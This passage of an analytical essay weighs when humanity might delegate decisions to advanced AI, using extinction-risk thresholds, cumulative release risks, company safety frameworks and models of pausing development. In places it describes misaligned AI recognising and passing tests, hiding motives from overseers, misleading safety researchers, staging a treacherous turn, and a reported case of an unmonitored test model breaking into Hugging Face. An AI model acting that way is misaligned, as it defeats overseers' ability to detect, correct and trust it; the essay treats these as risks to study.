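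The stakes determine how much else is worth giving up to reduce the risk. On the person-affecting view, people might reasonably delegate at a 5% risk to save patients who would die during a ten-year delay. A longtermist would wait, because they would value a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival far more than those lives. But if delay raised total risk even slightly, the same longtermist would want to delegate sooner, and saving lives would be an additional reason to do so.

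If a careful company withholds delegation and a careless rival goes ahead, the world may face the rival's 10% risk instead of the company's 5%. Restraint reduces the danger only if it leads others to slow down, or if the time gained makes somebody's AI safer. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept some extinction risk from AI because humanity faces so many other threats. Häggström puts the present risk from AI in double-digit percentages, far above anything Aaronson would accept.

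### Would refusing forever be a catastrophe?

The comparison changes completely if the alternative to delegating is never to delegate. Let r₀ be the risk of extinction in each century without delegation and r₁ the risk after people delegate successfully. When these risks are small, humanity's expected future is about 1/r centuries, so delegating at a one-off risk x gives a longer expected future whenever:

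x < 1 − r₁/r₀

This formula has the same form as Bostrom's for one person's life expectancy, with humanity's extinction rate in place of the person's death rate. If successful delegation would cut extinction risk from 1% a century to 0.01%, the break-even risk is 99%. If it would only halve extinction risk, the break-even risk is 50%, and if it would make no difference, the break-even risk is zero. A longtermist who would wait millions of years for a safer AI might therefore still accept a very high risk if the alternative were to wait forever.

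Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never gets close to the greatest technological abilities it could have. One of his examples is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. A permanent refusal to delegate to AI would fit the definition only if people could not reach those abilities with supervised AI. They might get there slowly, but Bostrom calls even a delay of several million years "brief" on this scale.

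How bad permanent stagnation would be depends on how good the future could otherwise have been. Having only Bostrom's 10^16 lives on Earth would mean losing almost all of a possible 10^52, and someone who maximised expected lives would risk near-certain extinction to avoid that loss. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future with a hundred billion free and very happy people alive at any one time, and finds no possible future good enough to justify giving that up for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better. Most people would probably agree, but anyone who does cannot also count 10^52 lives at full value to show that a minute risk from AI is intolerable.

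Governments can usually postpone delegation without giving it up forever, whereas extinction is permanent. Refusal is also hard to sustain indefinitely. Bostrom expects that the longer a plateau lasts, the more likely something is to break it. A ban might be most likely to last forever if an advanced AI enforced it, because the AI could copy itself and restore its original goals whenever they drifted. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that major treaties lapse unless governments renew them, and a treaty against delegation with such a clause would leave the choice open to later generations.

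## Where a risk becomes small enough to accept

Anyone who delegates to an AI accepts some chance of catastrophe. Critics often object to a "non-negligible" risk of extinction without saying what probability they would call negligible. The word could mean low enough to treat as zero, below a fixed limit, as low as every reasonable precaution can make it, or below a limit that depends on the benefit.

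### Four tests of the same risk

Suppose letting an AI approve drugs would save 10,000 lives but carry a one-in-a-million risk of killing all eight billion people. The expected loss is 8,000 lives, so delegating would save a net 2,000 lives on average.

A regulator who treats every probability below one in 100,000 as zero would delegate to an AI whose misalignment risk is below that threshold, even if delegating saved only ten lives. Ignoring small risks avoids the paradoxes that arise when tiny probabilities are multiplied by vast stakes, but it conflicts with expected-value calculations, which give weight to every probability.

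A regulator with a fixed risk threshold of one in ten million would refuse to delegate, even though doing so would save lives on average. The regulator can still use expected value to choose among options below the threshold. But a risk below the threshold is not automatically worth taking. A one-in-100-million risk of extinction means 80 expected deaths, which is too many if the AI brings no benefit.

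Many safety rules require operators to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further reductions would require too much sacrifice for what they achieve. If a month of extra testing would halve the AI's risk, it would save 4,000 lives in expectation, and the regulator should do it unless the delay would cause about as many deaths. This applies expected-value reasoning to each precaution, but it does not settle whether to accept the remaining risk, because a company could take every practicable precaution and still have an AI with a 5% chance of causing extinction.

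The break-even risk is a limit that changes with the benefit. Here it is 10,000 lives saved divided by eight billion lives at risk, or about 1.25 in a million, so the regulator should delegate. If the AI would save only 5,000 lives, the limit would fall to about 0.6 in a million and the regulator should refuse.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used numerical risk limits for decades. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death from a plant is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million a year. Between those levels, the operator must keep reducing the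 risk as far as reasonably practicable.

Neither limit transfers easily to AI. The aviation limit applies to an hour of flight, but an AI may run all year. At one in a billion per hour, a single system would have about a one in 114,000 chance of failing in a year. If 10,000 copies failed independently at that rate, the chance that at least one would fail in a year would be about 8%.

The nuclear limits cap the risk to each individual. An AI with a one-in-a-million yearly risk of causing extinction would give every person a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, which is at the edge of "broadly acceptable". But the expected death toll would be 8,000 a year. Safety engineers therefore distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a particular person dies, from societal risk, the chance of an accident that kills many people at once.

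Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, trace this distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people a year, similar to the risks people accept in daily life. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. In *Responsible Scaling*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tentatively suggested that companies choose a maximum yearly risk, measured before any safeguards, from a millionfold range of 0.01% to 0.00000001%.

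### From radioactive waste to the end of the world

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) tried to derive a limit on the risk of extinction from the limits that governments already apply to smaller accidents. He was responding to a dispute about a new particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Some people feared it could create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would absorb ordinary matter until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and they pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon.

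One group calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below one in 50 million, a bound it called "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd".

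Kent then asked what limit would be consistent with British rules on radioactive waste:

1. The rules do not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that kills about five people.
2. Killing many people is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths.
3. Killing six billion people is therefore at least 1.2 billion times as bad as killing five.
4. The yearly risk of killing everyone should therefore be at most one in a million divided by 1.2 billion, or roughly 10^-15.

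Kent set the limit far below 10^-15 a year, because people usually want extra protection against very large losses. His stricter version also counts future generations. If Earth's population stayed at ten billion for a billion years and each person lived for a century, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives. That is ten million times the present population, so the limit falls to 10^-22 a year.

The second step goes beyond the waste rules. Their figures apply to the people most at risk, typically a group of a few to a few hundred. If the purpose is to keep each person's risk low, the limit should be the same whether five people or five billion face the risk. Kent has to add the moral claim that the total number of deaths matters. Most people would probably accept this claim, since otherwise a government could ignore 8,000 expected deaths a year as long as everyone faced the same risk.

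Kent's limit is weaker in one respect, because it doesn't account for the benefits of taking a risk. A limit that suits waste disposal need not suit an AI that could save millions of lives. In the earlier estimate, a year without delegation meant 3.1 million preventable deaths, which would justify accepting an extra extinction risk of about 0.04 percentage points to avoid the delay. That is roughly 400 billion times Kent's limit. Kent grants that benefits could justify a higher risk, but points out that they could never make the risk negligible. A company that calls a 0.01% extinction risk negligible therefore has to defend a different claim from one that calls the risk worth taking.

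Some people involved in the collider decision preferred an "asteroid test", which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural one. Kent put the yearly risk of extinction from a large asteroid at between one in 100 million and one in a billion, at least a million times his own limit. He rejected the test because an existing danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by saying that everyone dies eventually.

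Another objection is that such a strict limit would stop most human activity. Kent replied that people had hardly tried to meet it, and that Brookhaven could have done more theoretical research and begun with cautious experiments before running the collider at full power. This reply is fair for a collider, whose possible failures physicists can analyse one at a time, but it's less convincing for an AI because its overseers don't know all the ways it could fail.

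### Two per cent, once or every time

Häggström reports that Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%. With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths. Spread over a century, the risk is about 0.02% a year, or 200 billion times Kent's limit. Aaronson's limit, unlike Kent's, takes into account that AI might remove other threats to humanity.

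Häggström does not give a figure of his own, but warns against applying 2% to each new model. If OpenAI may take a 2% risk with one model, it may presumably do so again with the next, and so may Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. If each release carries an independent risk p, the chance of surviving n releases is:

(1 − p)^n

If each release carries a 2% risk of human extinction, humanity has an 82% chance of surviving ten releases, a 49% chance of surviving 35, and a 13% chance of surviving 100.

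The collider physicists with the bound of one in 50 million made a similar mistake when they concluded that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their bound was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. If the true risk equalled the bound, the probability would be about 63%.

Aaronson's 2% was a limit for continued AI development as a whole, so Häggström is objecting to a misuse of it. Under Aaronson's limit, the combined risk of all releases must not exceed 2%. If people expected 35 releases, each could carry a risk of about 0.06%. If nobody knew how many there would be, the first could carry 1%, the next 0.5%, and so on, halving each time. The total would never exceed 2%, but the tenth release could carry a risk of only 0.002%.

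Companies would have to share the risk budget. If five companies each accepted a 2% risk, the total could reach almost 10%. The budget would also have to cover models that companies use only internally, since a misaligned system can do harm without a public release.

The risks of different releases are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all 35 models come from the same training method, which has a 2% chance of making every one of them hostile enough to cause extinction. The total risk is then only 2%, and surviving the first release is strong evidence that the others are safe. An aligned early model might also make later ones safer. But a misaligned one might pass on its aims, and later models may be more dangerous because they are more capable. If the first 30 releases each carried a 0.1% risk and the last five each carried a 10% risk, humanity would have a 97% chance of surviving the first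 30 but only a 57% chance of surviving all 35.

Overseers can keep total risk within a limit without knowing how the individual risks are related, because the total can't exceed their sum. For 35 releases at 2% each, the total is at most 70%. To keep it to 2% or less, overseers can make sure the individual risks add up to no more than 2%. This still depends on the individual estimates being right.

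### The atmosphere in 1945

Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, some physicists at Los Alamos wondered whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. A report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller gave strong physical reasons to think it could not. They added that there was a "distant probability" of the reaction spreading in a more complicated way than their analysis allowed, and called further work "highly desirable".

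Häggström treats the test as a decision to go ahead despite this unfinished analysis. The report he quotes is dated 1946, so the people who approved the test cannot have read that sentence in its final form. But the date hardly makes their decision look more careful, because it means the analysis still had gaps a year after the explosion.

In 1959 a magazine reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe were above three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Kent could find no calculation that would produce such a figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

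We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but that does not show that the decision was sound. The evidence for safety was an argument from established physics, and Compton's figure only made it look more precise. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will have. Häggström finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, where OpenAI judged that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating itself autonomously and called for further research, but still released it.

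### When the analysis may be wrong

A formula shows how much the hidden flaws that Bostrom warns of can matter. Let e be the chance that a safety argument is wrong, p the risk if it is right and q the risk if it is wrong. Then:

overall risk = (1 − e) × p + e × q

Suppose a safety argument gives a risk of one in a million but has a 1% chance of being wrong. The overall risk is one in a million or less only if the risk when the argument is wrong is also that low. If that second risk is 0.1%, the overall risk is about one in 91,000, and if it is 10%, the overall risk is about one in 1,000. Lowering the argument's estimate hardly helps. In the 0.1% case, even an estimate of zero would leave an overall risk of one in 100,000.

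The argument cannot support a one-in-a-million claim by itself, because it gives no information about what the risk would be if the argument were wrong. Its defenders need a separate reason to think the risk would still be tiny. If a second argument also had a 1% chance of error, the chance that both are wrong would be one in 10,000, but only if their errors are independent. Kent warns that the errors were not independent at Brookhaven, because the evidence from the Moon relied on some of the same theory as the other arguments for safety.

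Experts also misread their own results. A second group of collider physicists first wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. He suspects that they were thinking of a collider almost certain to destroy the Earth. In that case, cosmic rays would have produced about 10,000 dangerous particles on the Moon, and the Moon could hardly have survived. But if the risk were one in 10,000, cosmic rays would have produced only about one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. Kent's own paper mistakenly doubled one of the group's figures, and he did not correct it until 2015.

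An AI company can make this kind of mistake when it decides which safeguards a model needs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that, during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated its abilities. The company now requires monitoring when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning. This monitoring increases the computing power needed by about 20%.

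Aviation and nuclear engineers can combine failure rates for known parts into an estimate for the whole system. AI developers are much further from being able to do this. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that work on modelling AI risk was fragmented, with only partial quantitative studies. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, as an "aspirational north star". It says that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

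Testing alone would not support a one-in-a-million claim either. To be 95% confident that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, overseers would need about three million independent trials with no failures. Even those trials would show little about a misaligned AI that could recognise them and behave well in them.

### What AI companies say they will accept

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of the harm they would accept. Companies instead used capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions, and worried that numerical limits would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. They still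 recommended that companies set risk thresholds and use them to help choose capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks would become intolerable.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored them on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that none stated a tolerance combining the probability of harm with its severity. Meta scored 22% for setting a risk tolerance, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% and every other company less than 10%. Google DeepMind explicitly declined to set criteria for accepting misalignment risk because it considered its thresholds for that risk exploratory.

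Stelling and colleagues scored only the published frameworks, so some companies may have internal limits that the scores don't reflect. They also used standards from much older industries, which makes low scores less surprising. But leaving out a probability is a gap even by a lenient standard. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without saying how likely such harm would have to be for the company to stop.

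Some frameworks judge a model partly by how much risk it adds to what already exists. The versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the companies to consider whether rivals had released similar models with weaker safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies measure added risk against inconsistent baselines. Small additions can also accumulate, as risks can under a limit for each release. If ten companies in turn each add 0.1 percentage points to the existing risk, each can call its contribution small, but together they add one percentage point.

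More recent documents still describe acceptable risk mostly in words. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, counts a contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as severe harm. It says OpenAI estimates the probability of some harms and deploys a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", but the framework's rules for accepting risk set no maximum probability. OpenAI's earlier *Preparedness Framework*, which the company said in August 2026 it was rewriting, requires OpenAI to ensure risks are "sufficiently minimized" before it deploys a highly capable model.

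Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed to keeping risks "below acceptable levels". A more recent version recommends measures to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low" across the industry. Anthropic issued four versions between February and May 2026. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes quickly, but without a stated probability, outsiders can't easily tell whether a new version accepts more risk than the last.

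Experts' estimates of the risk do not establish how much risk is acceptable, because someone who expects a 10% risk may think that even 0.1% would be too much. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in several rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Even with practical safeguards, they gave all 24 more than a 5% chance. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

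## Waiting for more safety before delegating

People who find an AI too risky today can withhold delegation while researchers make it safer, so they choose when to delegate rather than whether to. Waiting is worthwhile only while safety work lowers the AI's risk faster than background risk does harm.

### When to stop waiting

Let P be the risk that delegating now would end in catastrophe, k the rate of safety progress and b the yearly background risk. Assume that people would lose everything in a catastrophe, and that successful delegation would end the background risk and bring benefits so large that life before it hardly counts in comparison.

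While people wait, P falls at a rate of k × P a year. They also die of other causes at a rate of b a year, but those deaths cost them the benefits only if delegating would have succeeded, which has a probability of 1 − P. Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as:

k × P > b × (1 − P)

The two sides are equal, and people should delegate, once P has fallen to:

P = b/(b + k)

The rule comes from a model Damon Binder published in 2021. Bostrom summarises Binder's result as a rule to launch superintelligence when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background risk. If safety means the chance of success, 1 − P, it improves at a proportional rate of kP/(1 − P). Setting that equal to b gives the same formula.

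If the misalignment risk starts at 20% and k is 0.5, the risk falls by 39% over a full year rather than 50%, because each day's cut applies to a slightly smaller risk. People alive today face a background risk of death of about 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life. They should delegate after 2.9 years, when the misalignment risk reaches 4.8%. A planner who cares only about humanity's survival, and puts the existential background risk at 0.1% a year, should wait 9.2 years, until the misalignment risk is 0.2%.

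| Date of delegation | Risk at that date | Chance that a person alive today benefits | Chance that humanity comes through safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| After 2.9 years | 4.8% | 89% | 95% |
| After 9.2 years | 0.2% | 79% | 99% |

The planner's date leaves people alive today no better off than delegating immediately, because about a fifth of them would die during the wait.

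A higher starting risk lengthens the wait without changing the risk at which it should end. If the risk started at 80%, people alive today would still delegate when it fell to 4.8%, but that would take 5.6 years.

The background risk in the formula, b, should include only the risk that delegation would remove. If delegation would prevent only the 3.1 million deaths a year in the earlier estimate, b is about 0.04%. People alive today should then wait 11 years, until misalignment risk is below 0.08%. That is longer than the planner would wait with a b of 0.1%.

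### Fast and slow safety progress

Bostrom's timing model adds the years people live before launch, which makes them slightly more patient. The risk at which waiting should end becomes:

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

As in the earlier formula, m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. With no safety progress, k is zero and the limit is 97%, the same as when the choice is between launching now and never launching. The table gives the limit for several rates of safety progress, along with the best delays Bostrom found for different starting risks.

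| Cut in risk each year | Risk at which waiting ends | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | 69% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
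| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. Fast progress soon brings the risk down to a low limit, while under slow progress, waiting adds so little safety that people do better to accept a high risk while they are still alive to benefit. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest wait in the table comes at 10% progress a year.

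The argument for launching early when progress is slow depends heavily on what people value. At 1% progress and a starting risk of 50%, a 3% discount rate lengthens Bostrom's best delay from zero to 29 years. The planner with a background risk of 0.1% would also wait. If k is 1% and the starting risk is 20%, the simple rule gives a delay of 79 years, until the risk falls to 9%.

### Pausing once the system exists

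A constant rate of safety progress is unrealistic, since researchers can learn more about a dangerous system once they can study it directly. Bostrom therefore separates the years before anyone can build a superintelligent system from a pause between building it and deploying it widely. During the pause, people have the AI but hold off on delegating to it.

In one version of the model, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, because researchers can probe the real system and use its abilities. The rate then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that, as they run out of easier problems. If the system is available now with a risk of 20%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, until the end of the 25% period. The risk at launch is still about 10%, but reducing it further would take too long.

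The same reasoning can favour building the system sooner and then pausing before launch, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, and safety work during that time would cut the risk by only 5% a year. If the risk started at 20% and people could choose when to build and when to launch, they would do best to build immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

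Hurrying to build the system is a gamble that the pause will happen. If a company reaches superintelligence early and then gives in to commercial pressure, it will have skipped the slow safety work beforehand and will also miss the faster work the pause was meant to allow. That faster work would use the system's abilities to study its own safety, and a misaligned system could mislead the researchers.

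Background risk may also change during the pause. Bostrom expects nearly superintelligent systems to make the world more dangerous before they make it healthier, because they could quickly help people build weapons while new medicines wait for trials. If the death rate doubled, the best pause in the example would shrink from 1.3 years to about seven months. A foreseeable treatment for ageing would lengthen the best pause, even before it arrived. If people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could expect fewer deaths during a 50-year wait than during ten years at today's rates.

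Overseers also learn during a pause, so they don't have to fix its length in advance. In Bostrom's testing model, they start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. They run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk of causing catastrophe fails a test 30% of the time. The overseers launch after enough passes and keep working on safety after failures. At the rates of progress above, they wait an average of 1.4 years if the initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

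Testing can delay a launch or bring it forward. In this example, it lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety work in the middle years cuts the risk by 10% a year instead of 5%, overseers without tests wait 6.3 years. With tests, they launch after an average of 4.2 years, at a slightly higher risk, because systems that keep passing don't need the full wait.

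Those gains require dangerous systems to fail more often than safe ones, and they disappear if a misaligned system can recognise the tests.

### The hazard ahead and the hazard of standing still

During a pause, people may still be running an AI that is already dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of operating the current model from the danger of moving to a stronger one. A pause stops the second but not the first. Building on the work of Binder and Bostrom, Gan values a month's pause as:

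m × A − w

A is the hazard still ahead, the sum of the monthly chances of catastrophe over the rest of development. Pausing for a month adds a hazard w, the chance of catastrophe from running the current model for that month. Safety research during the month removes a proportion m of all later hazard, so pausing is worthwhile if mA is greater than w.

Gan works through a scenario with figures from the AI Futures Project. At full speed, a company takes 18 months to get from an AI that automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75% chance that people lose control. That chance corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. A month of safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard, while a month's pause at the start adds only 0.002. Pausing for that month would therefore cut total hazard by about 0.12, lowering the chance that people lose control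 from 75% to 72%.

The value of pausing falls as development goes on and turns negative just before month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to keep running, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. A company that waits to pause until the danger is obvious may pause too late.

Gan's main case favors pausing at the beginning, whereas Bostrom advises pausing late, because the two models make different assumptions about research. Gan's main case assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout and that its lessons remain fully useful for stronger models. If productivity instead triples by the end and half of what researchers learn goes out of date, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month nine. Starting then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for starting at the beginning, so the timing still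 matters much less than whether the pause happens.

Slowing down can also make things worse. If safety research achieves nothing, a company that takes 30 months instead of 18 spends more time running dangerous models, which raises the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points in the scenario. Requiring companies to do their AI research with older models raises that chance by about 17 points, because most of the extra time then comes near the end.

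The paper's central question is whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline for development. In its scenario, the ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, and the deadline allows at most a year of delay, roughly the time a foreign rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Without safety work, the final model would be 57 times too dangerous, and making up the difference would take at least 17 months of research with all the company's computing power. Only 30 months are available, so if research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

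Gan also finds a policy that keeps both promises if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends the first year on safety research alone, then develops its models at the original pace and puts its spare computing power into safety. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. All these figures depend on forecasters' judgements. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, and a regulator who promises safety by a certain date is relying on that unknown number.

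### Six weeks, and sixty to ninety days

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company wants to improve its security and the model's alignment, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to alignment and related projects. In the stopping rule, the staff transfer raises k, and the delay lengthens the time over which k applies.

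Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a false claim made so publicly.

The delay may do little to postpone dangerous capabilities, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of this postponement as two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. With a risk of 20% and a k of 0.5, three extra days of safety work would reduce the risk by less than 0.1 percentage points.

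Amodei also wants the law to require a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A government agency could lengthen the period substantially. This would temporarily withhold one especially risky task from the new model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will itself wait 14 days as an experiment.

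Lifland estimates that the legal waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day version throughout, these milestones would still come about two and four weeks later, respectively. That is far more than the pretraining delay, because a wait before each new model joins the research slows every round of improvement, while a late start happens only once.

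Amodei opposes a full pause. In his November essay, he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". In his September essay, he hoped to gain a year or two for alignment work.

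Lifland answers that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so an international agreement would probably be necessary. The AI Futures Project would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. If China refused, the project would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing its lead.

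Much of this disagreement is about k, the rate of safety progress. Cutting a 20% risk to 1% takes six years if k is 0.5. Doing it in two years requires a k of 1.5, which means removing 78% of the remaining risk every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. Nobody has measured k, so the pessimistic estimate is no better established than the optimistic one, but a plan that works only if k is high needs some evidence that it is.

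### Does time buy safety?

The stopping rule assumes that the AI stays the same while researchers make it safer. But companies keep building stronger models, so the risk can rise during a wait. According to ABC News, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Waiting to delegate to a particular model gives researchers time to study it, but if stronger models keep replacing it, each year's safety work has to cover a harder problem.

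Rivals may also use the time to get ahead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that stopping alone is a bad bet for a company that sees a 20% risk if it builds the AI and a 40% risk if somebody else does. Whether that is right depends on how likely a rival is to overtake the company. If waiting a year would halve its own risk to 10%, waiting lowers the overall risk as long as the chance of being overtaken is below one in three.

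Even a country with a clear lead may not be able to wait long enough. For people alive today, the stopping rule gives a wait of 2.9 years, but a leading country may be able to stop for only about one year before a rival catches up. A risk that starts at 20% would still be 12% after that year. To bring it down to 4.8% by then, safety research would have to reduce the risk nearly three times as fast.

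Advocates of a pause mostly accept that one country should not stop alone. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also sign. A treaty would keep rivals from pulling ahead if every country complied, but Bostrom warns that some might cheat in secret, and that enforcement strict enough to prevent this could lead to worldwide totalitarian control. A more modest option is for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

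A pause imposed by one government could move the work to less careful countries, or into military programmes if it exempts national security. Bostrom sees fewer such dangers when a leading company pauses and gives up some of its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. The drawback is that the pause may be short, since a competitor may be only a few months behind.

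People can also pause too early. Amodei writes in his September essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers. Bostrom adds that the public might decide an early pause had been pointless and refuse a later one when it was needed. These are good reasons to plan what researchers will do during a pause, but weaker reasons to wait for certainty, since a pause late in development does harm in Gan's scenario.

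Computing power may accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden leap when the pause ends. Bostrom counts this as a danger, but in Gan's scenario it reduces risk. A year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing, because the company later moves through the most dangerous stages more quickly. That result assumes that the danger of each advance doesn't depend on its speed. If fast advances leave overseers less time to notice problems, the leap could cancel the benefit.

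The most serious difficulty is that overseers may measure progress with tests that miss the real problem. Suppose that, of a 20% risk, 15 percentage points come from faults that tests can reveal and five come from hidden motives that tests miss. Overseers who measure only the faults would follow the stopping rule and delegate after 2.3 years, believing the risk was 4.8% when it was almost 10%. More years of the same work would never bring the risk below 5%, and further waiting would be useful only with a way to detect hidden motives.

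A pause may also never end. The people with the power to end it will usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they lose little by postponing the decision, and their successors may postpone it too. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Stating in advance the level of risk at which the pause will end makes an indefinite pause less likely, but only if people can measure that risk.

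### Delegating in stages

Delegation can happen in stages. Bostrom expects advanced AI to enter the economy gradually and thinks the same considerations would apply. Unlike waiting, delegating in stages can show overseers how the AI behaves with real responsibility while they still make most decisions themselves.

An AI with a 20% risk of misalignment might bring a gain of 100 if aligned and a loss of 900 if not. Delegating everything to it would have an expected value of −100 (80 − 180), and a pilot covering a tenth of the decisions would have an expected value of −10. But if 80% of misaligned AIs would reveal their misalignment during the pilot, and overseers could then take the decisions back, full delegation after a clean pilot would add 44. The whole plan would then be worth 34, which is better than refusing to delegate. It breaks even if the pilot exposes about 61% of misaligned AIs,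 so it would fail if most of them were planning a treacherous turn, behaving well until they had full control of the decisions.

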